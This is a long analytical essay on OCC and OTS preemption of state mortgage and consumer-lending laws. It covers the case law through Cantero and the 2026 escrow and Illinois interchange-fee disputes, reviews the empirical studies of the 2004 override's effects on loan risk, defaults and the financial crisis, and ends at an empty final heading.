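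In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 against Linda Watters, Michigan's financial regulator. The majority reasoned that the bank could have made the same loans through its own departments, so Michigan could not regulate them merely because a subsidiary made them. The dissenters replied that Congress had protected national banks from such regulation but had never extended that protection to state-chartered companies that those banks owned.

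The decision came when the subprime market was already failing, but subsidiaries were protected before then. The Georgia order covered them in 2003, and federal appeals courts in California and New York upheld the OCC's position in 2005. Anyone measuring the effect of preemption should therefore count a national bank's mortgage subsidiary as exempt well before 2007.

In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court struck down part of the OCC's visitorial rule by 5 votes to 4, letting states enforce their own valid laws against national banks. States had to do so through the courts, and New York's attorney general could not demand a bank's records on his own authority before suing. The decision came after the crisis and gave the states only a partial victory, because it left the first OCC rule in place. New York could enforce its fair-lending law, which the OCC had never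 displaced, but no state could use the decision to revive a ban on balloon payments.

### Dodd-Frank's narrower test

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the OTS and ended its claim to occupy the whole field. The act's main provision on preemption, 12 U.S.C. § 25b, sets the preemption standards for national banks, and a separate provision extends them to federal thrifts. Section 25b covers state consumer financial laws, meaning laws that directly regulate the terms of a consumer's loan or account without discriminating against national banks.

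Federal law can displace a state lending law that has a discriminatory effect on national banks, that another federal statute preempts, or that prevents or significantly interferes with a national bank's powers (the *Barnett* test). Congress also overturned *Watters* by removing the protection for subsidiaries, and it confirmed that states may sue as *Cuomo* allowed.

The procedural limits were a response to the 2004 rules. Husch Blackwell's *A Primer on OCC Preemption Determinations* explains that the Comptroller must personally decide case by case, considering one state's law and any others with equivalent terms. The OCC could not, for instance, declare that federal law preempts all state debt-collection laws. Before it groups several states' laws, it must consult the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency Dodd-Frank created to protect borrowers. A court then weighs how thorough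 and persuasive the OCC's reasoning is.

The OCC took the view that little had changed. In 2011 it deleted the words "obstruct, impair, or condition" but kept most of its lists of displaced laws, arguing that the lists still met the *Barnett* test. Husch Blackwell, a law firm, found no final preemption determinations from the OCC between 2010 and the recent ones, so the new procedures went largely untested for about 15 years.

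### *Cantero* and the escrow laws

The Supreme Court took up the *Barnett* test again in *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024). Many mortgage lenders require borrowers to pay each month into an escrow account, which the lender uses to pay property taxes and insurance. New York requires lenders to pay at least 2% interest on these balances. A federal appeals court had ruled for Bank of America because it found that the law was an attempt to control a national bank's power, without considering how much the law affected that power.

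The Court unanimously rejected that shortcut. It required "a practical assessment of the nature and degree of the interference" and told lower courts to compare the state law with those in its earlier cases. In those cases, federal law preempted Florida's ban on national banks selling insurance that federal law let them sell, and New York's ban on the word "savings" in their advertisements. It did not preempt Kentucky's ordinary law on abandoned bank accounts. The Court drew no clear line between these examples and left the escrow question to the lower courts.

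To settle the question, the OCC proposed two rules in December 2025 and made them final in May 2026. One states that the terms of an escrow account, including any interest, are a business decision for each national bank. The other, the OCC's *Preemption Determination* (2026), concludes that federal law preempts New York's escrow law and 13 equivalent laws in other states and territories because those laws interfere with banks' freedom to make that decision.

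Supporters of the OCC offered some evidence that these laws do borrowers little good. One commenter submitted a case study of Iowa, which had repealed its requirement. The study found that before the repeal, lenders recovered most of the interest they paid by charging higher fees for making loans. From lower-income borrowers, they recovered more than they paid them in interest. The OCC mentioned the study but said it had not relied on any technical studies or data. It considered preemption mainly a question of law, and said precedents, the text of the laws and common sense could therefore serve as the "substantial evidence" that Dodd-Frank requires.

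Ten states sued the OCC in August 2026 to invalidate its mortgage escrow rule. Hinshaw's *Ten State Attorneys General Seek to Invalidate OCC Mortgage Escrow Rule* (2026) reports that they accuse the agency of "creating a new national bank power solely to preempt" their laws and of relying on speculation when Dodd-Frank requires evidence. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues to Block Trump Administration's Unlawful Handout* (2026) defends the escrow laws as a way to stop lenders from profiting from interest-free deposits. Law360's *States Rip OCC's 'Beltway-Centric' Bid To Move Escrow Suit* reports that the OCC asked the court in Oregon to dismiss or move the case, and that the states opposed this.

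The states' objection about evidence is serious. If *Barnett* and *Cantero* require a judgment about the degree of interference, it is hard to see how an agency can make that judgment without knowing roughly what a law costs banks. But the appeals courts disagree with one another. In 2025 the First Circuit let a case under Rhode Island's escrow law proceed because the bank had not shown significant practical interference, and the Ninth Circuit let California's law stand. In May 2026 the Second Circuit, reconsidering *Cantero*, held that federal law preempts New York's law and that a bank needs no evidence of real-world effects.

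The Supreme Court declined to hear the Rhode Island case in April 2026, before the Second Circuit ruled. The docket for *Flagstar Bank, N.A. v. William Kivett* (2026) shows that in October the Court asked the Solicitor General for the federal government's view of the California case. In the New York case, 26 states and the District of Columbia have backed the borrowers' request for review. The docket for *Alex Cantero v. Bank of America, N.A* (2026) lists Idaho, Oklahoma and Wyoming among them, so Republican states also object to the OCC's approach.

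### Illinois card fees

In the Illinois case, an OCC rule changed the result of a lawsuit within four months. When a customer pays by card, the merchant pays an interchange fee to the bank that issued the card. A 2024 Illinois law bans that fee on the part of a payment that covers taxes or tips and sets a penalty of $1,000 per transaction. It also restricts what banks may do with transaction data.

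In February 2026 Judge Virginia Kendall blocked the data provision but upheld the fee ban. According to Fintech and Digital Assets' *Federal Court Partially Upholds Illinois Law Limiting Interchange Fees* (2026), she reasoned that the ban did not directly regulate national banks because card networks such as Visa set the fees. In April the OCC amended its regulations to state that national banks may receive such fees even when a third party sets them. The same day, its *Order Preempting the Illinois Interchange Fee Prohibition Act* (2026) declared that federal law preempts the Illinois law. The OCC issued both as interim measures and invited comments afterward, citing an urgent need for clarity before the law took effect in July.

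The appeals court sent the case back for the judge to consider the new rule. On June 1 she barred Illinois from enforcing the fee ban against national banks, a change that Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Interchange Fee Litigation Takes Important Turn* (2026) attributes to the OCC's rule. Her order also protects federal thrifts, banks chartered in other states and the card networks, according to Fintech and Digital Assets' *Illinois Interchange Fee Law Maxes Out After Permanent Injunction and Legislative Postponement* (2026). Sanneh (2026) reported in *Judge adds credit unions to Illinois swipe fee injunction* that she added federal credit unions in September, after their regulator issued similar rules. Illinois has postponed the law.

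The OCC used a similar method on escrow accounts. It first writes a bank's freedom of choice into a federal regulation, then finds that a state law conflicts with that regulation. If courts accept this, Dodd-Frank's limits on preemption determinations will matter less, because the regulation will have largely established the conflict before the agency makes a determination. The OCC says it is only putting long-standing powers into writing. In November merchants' groups sued in Washington to overturn the card-fee rules, calling the effort "slapdash" and beyond the agency's authority, according to Law360's *Merchants Sue OCC Over Push To Preempt Ill. Swipe-Fee Law*.

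## Whether the override made mortgages riskier

The mortgage rules that the OCC issued in January 2004 changed the law for only some lenders, so their effects are easier to measure than those of most regulations. National banks in states with strong anti-predatory-lending laws could now make loans that those states had banned. National banks in states without such laws gained nothing, and independent mortgage companies, which take no deposits and hold no federal charter, still had to obey state law wherever they lent.

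Economists call this a natural experiment because the rules, rather than random assignment, divided lenders into groups, and the division had little to do with how risky any particular borrower was. If the override made mortgages riskier, national banks in strong-law states should have changed their lending more than national banks elsewhere, and more than the independent companies they competed with.

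Federal thrifts had been exempt from state lending laws since 1996, and some states let their own banks share the national banks' exemption. For reasons like these, *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010), a University of North Carolina study, left out thrifts, state banks and credit unions and compared national banks only with independent mortgage companies. The override's starting date is a little uncertain. The OCC had already exempted national banks from Georgia's law in August 2003, and some banks may have loosened their lending early because they expected the same elsewhere. Either the Georgia exemption or early loosening would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

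### Working through the comparison

The studies use difference-in-differences, the method Ho and Pennington-Cross applied to the state laws themselves. Take an outcome such as the share of loans with a risky feature. Let B be that share at national banks in strong-law states and C the share in a comparison group. Then:

effect = (B after − B before) − (C after − C before)

The second bracket estimates how much B would have changed without the override. The accuracy of the result depends on whether the two groups would then have changed by the same amount.

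This worked example uses figures published by Ding and colleagues. The table shows the share of all adjustable-rate refinancings in their sample that had at least one of four features: a prepayment penalty, a balloon payment, negative amortization, or an interest-only period, during which the borrower repays no principal.

| Lender and state | Loans made 2002–03 | Loans made 2005–06 | Change (points) |
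|---|---|---|---|
| National banks, strong-law states | 50.3% | 80.3% | +30.1 |
| National banks, other states | 74.1% | 89.3% | +15.3 |
| Independent companies, strong-law states | 53.1% | 79.1% | +26.0 |
| Independent companies, other states | 74.7% | 91.3% | +16.6 |

The share of loans with a risky feature rose by 30.1 points at national banks in strong-law states and by 15.3 points at national banks elsewhere, a difference of 14.8 points. The override probably doesn't explain all of that difference, because independent companies, which it did not exempt from state law, show a similar pattern, with a difference of 9.4 points. Subtracting the 9.4 points leaves about 5, a result economists call a triple difference. Part of the 9.4 points may reflect a limit on how much the share could rise in the other states, where about three quarters of loans already had a risky feature in 2002–03.

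For fixed-rate refinancings, the choice of scale can change which lenders show the larger increase in risky loans. In strong-law states, the share of loans with a risky feature rose from 11.2% to 29.2% at national banks and from 37.7% to 60.9% at independent companies. That is an increase of 18 percentage points at national banks and 23 at independent companies. Ding and colleagues used odds, the number of loans with a risky feature for each loan without one. National banks' odds more than tripled, from 0.13 to 0.41, while independent companies' odds rose about 2.6 times, from 0.61 to 1.56. Dividing the first increase by the second gives 1.27, a 27% increase in national banks' odds relative to those of independent companies.

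Both calculations are correct. Odds are a reasonable scale for groups that start far apart, but percentage points show how many more borrowers received a risky loan. In percentage points, national banks did not outpace the independent companies in fixed-rate refinancing. These raw shares also don't adjust for differences among borrowers, so they are weak evidence on their own.

### National banks and prepayment penalties

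*Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) provides stronger evidence on loan terms. It compares national banks in states with anti-predatory-lending laws with national banks in states without them. After the override, national banks in states with these laws made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties, relative to those in other states. State laws had restricted these penalties directly, so one would expect banks to use their new freedom here.

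The most conservative estimate in an earlier draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015), is that national banks became about 14% more likely than other lenders to attach a penalty, at a time when about 30% of all loans in the data had one. The draft compared loans made in the same county in the same month, so a local surge in mortgage demand should have affected both groups.

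The prepayment penalty also makes other risky terms profitable. A lender that offers a low teaser rate, or lets the debt grow at first, earns most of its money later. It loses that income if the borrower refinances before the rate rises, so it uses the penalty to discourage early refinancing.

The draft's figures are best read as rough estimates, because the claims changed before publication. In 2015 the three economists reported that national banks had increased both negative amortization and prepayment penalties. For national banks, their published summary mentions only the penalties, and they dropped "race to the bottom" from the title.

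### How risky terms spread to competitors

Lenders that still had to obey state law now faced competitors that did not. Di Maggio and colleagues found that in counties where national banks had a large market share, other lenders began offering more loans with risky features that state law had not restricted. One was deferred amortization, which lets a borrower put off repaying the principal. The lenders earned higher margins on these loans and used teaser rates to attract borrowers.

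In the 2015 draft, the increase was 7% for adjustable-rate loans and 4% to 5% for interest-only loans and loans with deferred amortization. These increases appeared in counties where national banks were strong, but not where they were weak. Competition from national banks would produce that pattern, but a nationwide trend toward exotic mortgages alone would not. In the more competitive counties, the other lenders' loans also became 3.5% more likely to default, mainly because of the complex loans. *Spillover effects of financial deregulation* (Wu, Sam and Wang, 2024) is one of the later studies of this kind of spread.

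These lenders therefore remained subject to state law and could comply with it fully, yet their customers were less protected than before. A ban on prepayment penalties does little for a borrower whose lender switches to a loan with low payments for two years and much higher ones afterward. A legislature could extend the law to cover the new terms, but only for the lenders it still controlled, which would put those lenders at a further disadvantage.

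The spread of risky terms also makes the override's effect harder to measure. Ding and colleagues treated changes at independent companies as the market trend and subtracted them. If the override caused part of those changes, Ding and colleagues subtracted part of its effect, and their estimates are too low. Di Maggio and colleagues largely avoided this problem in 2019 by comparing national banks in different states, though differences between the states' housing markets are more likely to distort that comparison.

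### More credit, higher prices and more jobs

An override could also increase the amount of lending without making any individual loan worse. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) measured this by county. In 2003, national banks' share of home-purchase lending ranged from 5% to 88% across counties. In states with strong laws, the override should have mattered more where that share was already high. The paper took the difference between high-share and low-share counties in those states, then subtracted the same difference for states without strong laws.

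They found that after the override, annual home-purchase lending was 11% to 15% higher in the tenth of strong-law counties where national banks were most prominent than in the tenth where they were least prominent. A 10% increase in lending raised annual house-price growth by 3.3 percentage points. It also raised employment by 2.2% in businesses that depend on local customers, mainly shops and restaurants. Earlier drafts gave markedly different figures, so these come from the final, peer-reviewed version.

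The average debt-to-income ratio on national banks' new loans in strong-law states also rose by about 9% relative to other lenders' loans. This is closer to evidence of risk than the lending totals are, because borrowers with more debt relative to their income are less able to keep paying if they lose a job or their monthly payment rises.

In Di Maggio and Kermani's comparison by type of lender, national banks' lending in strong-law states roughly kept pace with national banks' lending elsewhere after 2004, while other lenders in strong-law states fell about 9% behind their counterparts elsewhere. Di Maggio and Kermani describe the lending result as an increase by national banks, but these coefficients support a more modest description. They fit an override that spared national banks a restriction their competitors still faced.

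These lending figures cover loans to buy homes, but state laws generally restricted refinancing more heavily. An effect this large on purchase lending is therefore harder to explain than one on refinancing would be, even though some laws did cover purchase loans and easier refinancing can raise house prices and so let buyers borrow more.

The additional credit let some borrowers buy homes they could keep, and others got jobs in a stronger local economy. During the boom, serious delinquencies fell in the counties most exposed to the override. Di Maggio and Kermani estimate a drop of about 0.4 percentage points, roughly 30% of the average rate of 1.25%. They think easier credit let struggling households avoid default. A regulator reviewing the override in 2006 could have cited this decline as evidence that the policy was helping borrowers.

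The same counties then had a deeper bust. Between 2007 and 2009, annual lending was about 21% lower in the counties where national banks were most prominent than in those where they were least prominent. House prices and employment also fell further in the first group between 2008 and 2010.

### The evidence on defaults

Ding and colleagues tested whether the override made loans more likely to default. They matched records of securitized mortgages to federal lending data that identified each lender's regulator. Their final sample had about 1.07 million nonprime 30-year first mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

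They adjusted for credit scores, the size of the debt relative to the house's value and to income, local unemployment and house prices. They did not adjust for loan features such as prepayment penalties, because the override worked partly by changing those features. They calculated how much the odds of default on national banks' mortgages had risen in strong-law states and divided that by the increase for independent companies' mortgages in the same states. A figure of 1.20 means the odds rose 20% more for national banks' mortgages.

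| Type of loan | Made in 2004 | Made in 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinancing | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Adjustable-rate refinancing | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Fixed-rate purchase | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| Adjustable-rate purchase | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Only fixed-rate refinance loans show a clear increase in default risk, and they made up about 17% of the sample. About 8.7% of the fixed-rate refinance loans that national banks made in strong-law states in 2005–06 defaulted. If the override raised the odds of default by 20%, the rate without it would have been roughly 7.4%, so the override would account for a little over one default per hundred loans. For adjustable-rate purchase loans, the largest category, the odds of default on national banks' loans fell substantially relative to those on independent companies' loans.

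Ding and colleagues concluded that the override increased default risk in refinancing, where the state laws were stricter. This difference in state law explains fairly well why refinancing and purchase loans had different results, but not why adjustable-rate refinancing shows no effect. Part of the reason may be that many adjustable-rate refinance loans had teaser rates that kept them below the states' price triggers, so there was less state protection to override.

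The result for adjustable-rate refinancing also depends on the comparison. Ding and colleagues measured every group against national banks in states without strong laws, but that group cancels out of their final calculation. The published coefficients for these loans can be used to include independent companies in those states too. This triple difference gives an increase of about 22% for loans made in 2004 and none for those made in 2005–06. The finding of no effect therefore holds under both comparisons for the later loans, but not for the earlier ones.

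The sample is also limited to loans that lenders had sold for securitization and that were still outstanding in December 2006. A borrower who took out a loan in 2002 and refinanced or lost the house in 2005 does not appear. State bans on prepayment penalties made refinancing easier, so the older loans that remained may differ between states in ways that credit scores do not capture. The study also gives no margin of error for the final ratios.

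The National State Attorneys General Program at Columbia Law School funded the work, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010). The program had an interest in the subject because state attorneys general were among the OCC's main opponents. That is a reason to read the tables as well as the conclusions, but the tables include the results that did not favor the attorneys general. *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (2012), the journal version, uses the same differences among states and lenders.

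Di Maggio and Kermani's evidence on defaults covers whole counties. They compare strong-law counties where national banks were most and least prominent, and report that the override raised serious delinquencies by about 1.5 percentage points between 2008 and 2010, from a rate of 4.8%. Multiplying their coefficient by the 20-point difference in national banks' market share between those counties gives a figure closer to 1.1 points. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. It becomes somewhat stronger when they adjust for the growth of securitization, but loses significance when they adjust for small-business lending.

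The estimated effect was much larger in the third of counties with the most subprime borrowers than in the rest, where it was close to zero. This makes the finding more credible, because state laws against predatory lending mattered most to subprime borrowers. But defaults in 2009 are hard to trace to a rule issued in 2004. Di Maggio and Kermani acknowledge that their method identifies the causes of the boom better than those of the bust.

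### What bank investors expected

Share prices offer a different kind of evidence because they reflect what investors thought the override would be worth before anyone knew how the loans would perform. In *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (2004), Whalen, an economist at the OCC, examined four days when the agency revealed its plans, from its first notice about Georgia in February 2003 to the final rules in January 2004. For each day, he estimated how far a bank's shares moved beyond what the general stock market would predict.

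Shares in 43 companies that owned only national banks gained 1.62% over the four days, too little to distinguish from chance. The gain was 0.61% at the large companies, which was also not significant, and 2.30% at small companies operating in several states, which was significant. Shares in 75 companies that owned only state banks gained 0.59%, so investors apparently did not expect the override to hurt these companies.

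Whalen saw modest support for the OCC's argument about the cost of complying with many state laws, since a small bank has fewer loans to spread that cost over. The large banks' results also don't suggest that investors expected a windfall from loans that state laws had banned.

However, savings on paperwork and profits on riskier loans both raise a bank's share price, so share prices cannot be used to tell them apart. Many of the banks in the sample may have had little subprime business. Only five of the 183 companies on a 2002 government list of specialist subprime lenders were commercial banks, although those five made 27% of the listed companies' mortgages. Several of the announcements combined the news about state laws with warnings against predatory lending. Investors in 2004 could also have been wrong about the risks, as many investors in mortgage securities were.

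### Other possible explanations

National banks were expanding into subprime mortgages for reasons unrelated to the override, partly by buying independent lenders. Their share of high-cost lending in strong-law states rose from 9% in 2004 to 20% in 2007, according to the Center for Responsible Lending. If a bank buys a mortgage company and changes nothing about its loans, the company's defaults now count as the bank's, so national banks appear to have become riskier even though no borrower has received a different loan. This change is an effect of the override if the bank bought the company to escape state law, but not if it wanted the company's customers. None of the studies separates these motives well.

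States without strong laws help test whether a general expansion by national banks explains the results, since banks could buy lenders there too. Di Maggio and Kermani ran the test separately in those states, where the override should have had no effect. After 2004, counties with many national banks did not differ significantly from counties with few in lending, house prices, employment or delinquencies. A general expansion should have produced a difference there as well.

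Borrowers may also have moved between lenders. If state law required an independent company to refuse someone, that person could now go to a national bank. The bank's borrowers would become riskier even if the total number of risky loans stayed the same. The 2015 draft by Di Maggio and colleagues found that national banks' borrowers did become riskier after the override. Their credit scores averaged 40 points lower, and their loans were larger relative to their homes' value.

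To check whether this explained the riskier terms, they matched each national bank's loan with one that another lender made in the same quarter and ZIP code to a borrower with a similar credit score. National banks' loans still had riskier terms. Total lending also rose in counties where national banks were prominent, which would not have happened if borrowers had only switched lenders. Such switching could distort Ding and colleagues' default estimates more, because those estimates compare lenders rather than places and can adjust only for the borrower characteristics in the data.

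The housing boom is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. California had a strong law and accounted for nearly a quarter of the loans in the North Carolina data. If booming markets happened to have both strong laws and many national banks, the boom's effects could be mistaken for the override's. Di Maggio and Kermani found no sign of this before 2004, when the counties they compared were following similar trends. They also still found effects on lending and house prices when they compared neighborhoods in the same metropolitan area, within ten miles of a border between a state with a law and a state without one.

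They also repeated the analysis without California, Florida, Nevada and Arizona, where the boom was most extreme. The effects on lending and house prices remained statistically significant, but the lending estimate fell by about two fifths and the house-price estimate by more than half. The effect on employment was no longer distinguishable from zero. So the override probably increased lending outside those four states too, but the headline figures depend heavily on them.

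### How much risk the override added for borrowers

The studies agree most closely on loan terms. After 2004, a borrower at a national bank in a strong-law state was more likely to receive a prepayment penalty. Where national banks dominated the market, customers of other lenders were more likely to receive risky terms of other kinds. The evidence that lending increased is also fairly strong, though it comes mainly from one study and the size of the increase is uncertain. The evidence that the override caused more defaults is weaker. It is clear for only one of the four loan types that Ding and colleagues examined, and the county evidence is less reliable for the period when defaults were rising.

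The papers that agree are also not fully independent of one another. Di Maggio and Kermani took their list of strong-law states from the North Carolina team, and their later work with Korgaonkar uses the same basic design, so a mistake in classifying laws as strong could affect several results. Reassuringly, when Di Maggio and Kermani weighted each state by the strictness scores that Bostic and colleagues had given its law, they still found that the override had significant effects on lending, house prices, employment and delinquencies during the boom.

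Default rates also don't capture everything borrowers lost. The hypothetical homeowner whose prepayment penalty kept her in an 11% loan never misses a payment, so she would count as a success in default statistics. Ding and colleagues knew of no reliable data on the home equity that borrowers lose to expensive loans and repeated refinancing, and left such losses out of their estimates.

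## How much of the financial crisis the override explains

The evidence on loan terms and defaults supports the limited claim that the override led the lenders it freed to make some riskier loans. Opponents of preemption have often claimed much more. The National Consumer Law Center's *Preemption and Regulatory Reform* (2009), a white paper from an advocacy group, called the preemption of state mortgage law "a significant cause of the current crisis." John Dugan, who became head of the OCC in 2005, rejected this claim.

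### Why a real effect can explain little

The larger claim can be weak even if the limited one is true, because national banks made a small share of the loans that failed. The OCC's *Activities of National Banks Related to Subprime Lending* (2010) counted nonprime loans made from 2005 to 2007. These include subprime loans and Alt-A loans, which went to people with better credit but often with little proof of income. By November 2009, 1.27 million of the counted loans had entered foreclosure, and national banks and their operating subsidiaries had made 10.3% of those.

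Suppose the override raised the odds of foreclosure by 20% on every nonprime loan these banks made. That is generous to the critics, since Ding and colleagues found an increase in defaults of that size only for fixed-rate refinancing in strong-law states. About 22% of the banks' nonprime loans entered foreclosure, so without the override the rate would have been about 19%. The override's share of all nonprime foreclosures is then:

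10.3% × (22 − 19) / 22 = 1.4%

That is about 18,000 foreclosures. If the increase applied only to fixed-rate refinancing, which made up about 17% of the loans Ding and colleagues studied, the number would be closer to 3,000. Even if the override had caused every foreclosure on a national bank's loan, almost 90% of the total would still have happened.

### Whose loans they were

The National Consumer Law Center reported much larger market shares for 2006. It attributed 32% of subprime lending, 40% of Alt-A lending, and 51% of interest-only and option adjustable-rate lending, counted together, to federally chartered lenders. (An option loan lets the borrower choose a monthly payment that may not cover the interest.) Like the OCC figures in the table, these figures combine national banks and federal thrifts.

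| Type of loan | Law Center, 2006: national banks and thrifts | OCC, 2005–07: national banks and thrifts | OCC, 2005–07: national banks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 32% | 22% | 11% |
| Alt-A | 40% | 48% | 17% |
| Interest-only and option adjustable-rate | 51% | No figure | No figure |

Federally chartered lenders have a larger share of Alt-A loans in the OCC's data than in their critics' figures. Much of the dispute is therefore about thrifts. Three thrift lenders, IndyMac, Washington Mutual and WMC, account for 28 of the 40 percentage points in the Law Center's Alt-A figure. The OTS had exempted thrifts from state lending law in 1996, so their loans are relevant to an argument against federal preemption in general but not to the OCC's 2004 changes.

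The subprime figures differ partly because of how banking groups organize themselves. A holding company can own both a bank and a separate mortgage company, known as an affiliate. State law still applied to the affiliate but largely not to the bank or its subsidiaries. Wells Fargo, for instance, lent through both its national bank and an affiliate that the Federal Reserve and the states supervised. The Law Center counted CitiMortgage's loans for all of 2006, although the company became a subsidiary of a national bank only that October. It also included a subsidiary of a state bank, and it attributed $33 billion of subprime loans to WMC when its source gave $11 billion. The OCC corrected the last two errors and a smaller one, which reduced the 32% to 26%.

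The 51% figure also appears to be too high. The Law Center gives Wells Fargo 17.7% of that market for $94 billion of loans but Washington Mutual only 8.8% for $68 billion. The other lenders' figures imply that Wells Fargo's share was about 12% and the total about 46%. That is still a large share, and the OCC's count doesn't contradict it, because that count covers only nonprime loans and many of these went to prime borrowers.

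The OCC's count has other weaknesses. Its database covers only securitized loans, and about 43% of them had no named lender. The OCC also assigned each loan to the company that made it, so its count for national banks excludes loans they bought from other lenders. When the agency tried different ways of dividing loans between banks and their affiliates, the national banks' nonprime share ranged from 11% to 15%. No figure in that range changes the earlier arithmetic much.

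The law professor Patricia McCoy gave a higher figure, telling senators that banks, thrifts and their affiliates made 54% of higher-priced home loans in 2006 and almost 80% in 2007 (McCoy, 2009). The OCC calculated that the shares were 41% and 62% without the affiliates. The share rose in 2007 because independent mortgage companies were collapsing, even though banks and their affiliates made fewer of these loans that year.

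The OCC also stressed that national banks' nonprime loans entered foreclosure less often than the market average, 22.0% against 25.7%. Most of that advantage came from Alt-A loans. For subprime loans, the rates were 25.9% and 26.7%, and state-chartered banks did slightly better than national banks. National banks had a clearer advantage in the share of subprime borrowers who fell at least 60 days behind. But even where national banks' loans performed better than their competitors', they could still have performed worse than they would have under state law.

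### What the states could have done

Defenders of preemption have a strong argument, because lenders without federal charters made most nonprime loans. Lenders supervised only by the states made 57%, and state-chartered banks made another 15%. New Century, which had the most foreclosures on the OCC's list for the ten hardest-hit metropolitan areas, had no federal banking supervisor. Ameriquest, which settled with state officials in 2006, also ranked high on that list.

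*Statement of John C. Dugan* (2010) also argues that if preemption had caused the subprime boom, lending should have moved into national banks, and holding companies with a choice should have lent through their banks. But HSBC, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Countrywide made most of their subprime loans through affiliates that had to obey state law. Escaping state law was evidently not their main consideration. It seems to have mattered more to National City, which had asked for the Georgia exemption. Until late 2006, its bank owned First Franklin, that year's tenth-largest subprime lender.

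Many states also used little of the power they had. Half had no anti-predatory-lending law when the OCC acted, and the laws in Florida and Nevada, where the housing boom was especially extreme, added little to the federal statute. Many state laws applied only to refinancing, so the OCC had nothing to preempt when a bank lent someone money to buy a house.

Dugan called most mortgage brokers "virtually unregulated." He was defending his agency, but evidence from his opponents gives his claim some support. The National Consumer Law Center reported in September 2009 that 49 states had adopted uniform licensing laws for brokers within the previous year. Some states had regulated brokers before then, but the uniform laws came after the market had collapsed.

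Even a well-enforced state law might have missed many of the loans that failed. Dugan distinguished predatory loans from legal but badly underwritten ones, where lenders did not verify incomes, required no real down payment and counted on house prices to keep rising. North Carolina's ability-to-repay rule applied only to loans priced above its triggers, and an option loan with a low starting rate could easily fall below them.

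These points make it hard to call preemption the main cause of the crisis, but it may still have contributed. *A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption*, a 2014 law review article by Bailey, argues that it contributed nothing and emphasizes that preemption did not apply to state-regulated lenders. That is true of the OCC's rules, but those lenders competed with national banks, and older federal statutes protected them from some state laws.

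### Limits on state power that market shares miss

The states had less control over "state-regulated" lenders than that label suggests. The National Consumer Law Center notes that the 1980 and 1982 statutes limited state regulation of mortgage terms, whoever made the loan. This is a good reason not to blame the states for all of the 72% of nonprime loans that came from lenders under their authority, but it does not mean the 2004 override had a larger effect.

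Competition from exempt lenders is a more direct reply. Di Maggio and colleagues found that where national banks were strong, other lenders began offering riskier terms. Dugan described the opposite pressure, in which brokers and independent lenders took business from banks and pushed them to lower their standards. Both could have happened, but the county evidence means that some loans from state-regulated lenders should be counted among the override's effects.

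National banks also financed the independent lenders. American Banker's *Dugan Is Wrong About Blame for Crisis*, an opinion piece, called nonbank lenders "merely conduits for the big financial players." According to the OCC, at the end of 2006 large national banks had offered subprime lenders $32.9 billion in short-term credit, in a market of more than $200 billion, and the lenders had drawn $12.4 billion of it. National banks also held between 5% and 9% of mortgage securities issued without government backing. These figures are relevant to how well the OCC supervised its banks, but they are weak evidence about preemption, since the banks could have financed and invested in subprime lending without the 2004 rules.

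State officials also lost part of their role in warning of abusive lending, but losing the power to act on what they saw probably mattered more. They hear from cheated borrowers, and before 2004 they could respond with a new law or an investigation that covered national banks too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Angelides and The Audit* argues that the states "all but begged" the OCC to act against abusive lenders or let them do it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, found that the Federal Reserve heard warnings from many sources and still did not use its power to set mortgage standards for every lender.

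The case against preemption may be stronger for federal thrifts than for national banks. Thrifts made more nonprime loans than national banks did, and 31.2% of their subprime loans entered foreclosure, the highest rate for any group of lenders the OCC counted. They had also been exempt from state lending law for longer. The Center for Responsible Lending's *The Second S&L Scandal* reports that the OTS cut its staff by a quarter between 2001 and 2004 while its director promised thrifts freedom from "regulatory intrusion." But there is no before-and-after study of the 1996 rule like those of the 2004 override, so nobody can separate the effect of losing state law from the effect of weak federal supervision.

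### What the Commission concluded

The Commission took up the dispute at a hearing in April 2010. Its chair, Phil Angelides, told Dugan and his predecessor, John Hawke, "You tied the hands of the states and then you sat on your hands" (Medill News Service, *John Dugan*, 2010). Dugan replied that preemption had not caused the weak lending standards.

Six of the ten commissioners signed the majority report in January 2011. In their conclusions, they criticized the OCC and the OTS in one sentence, writing that the agencies, "caught up in turf wars, preempted state regulators from reining in abuses." They used stronger language elsewhere in the report, finding that the OCC's preemption ended up "preventing adequate protection for borrowers" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump's New Bank Regulator*, 2017). But they did not treat preemption as a leading cause of the crisis. Their main example of regulatory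 failure was the Federal Reserve, and they also blamed excessive borrowing, poor risk management and the credit rating agencies.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority gave more weight to another federal override than to the OCC's mortgage rules. A law passed in 2000 barred both federal and state regulation of over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that let financial firms bet on or insure against events such as loan defaults. The Commission called the law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis." Unlike the OCC's rules, it left no federal regulation in place of the state regulation it removed.

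The four other commissioners dissented. Three of them, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, listed ten essential causes in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, and preemption was not among them. They pointed out that Britain, Spain, Ireland and other countries with very different mortgage systems also had housing bubbles, so something peculiar to American regulation could not be the whole explanation. They did agree that nonbank lenders had done "tremendous damage" under ineffective regulation.

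Wallison's *Dissenting Statement* (2011) blamed the crisis on federal policies to expand home ownership and denied that any significant financial deregulation had occurred in 30 years. The OTS and OCC rules are hard to reconcile with that denial, at least for state law. Wallison is more persuasive in objecting that the majority never showed how common predatory lending was. Without that number, no one can say how many of the failed loans a predatory-lending law would have stopped.

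### A rough range

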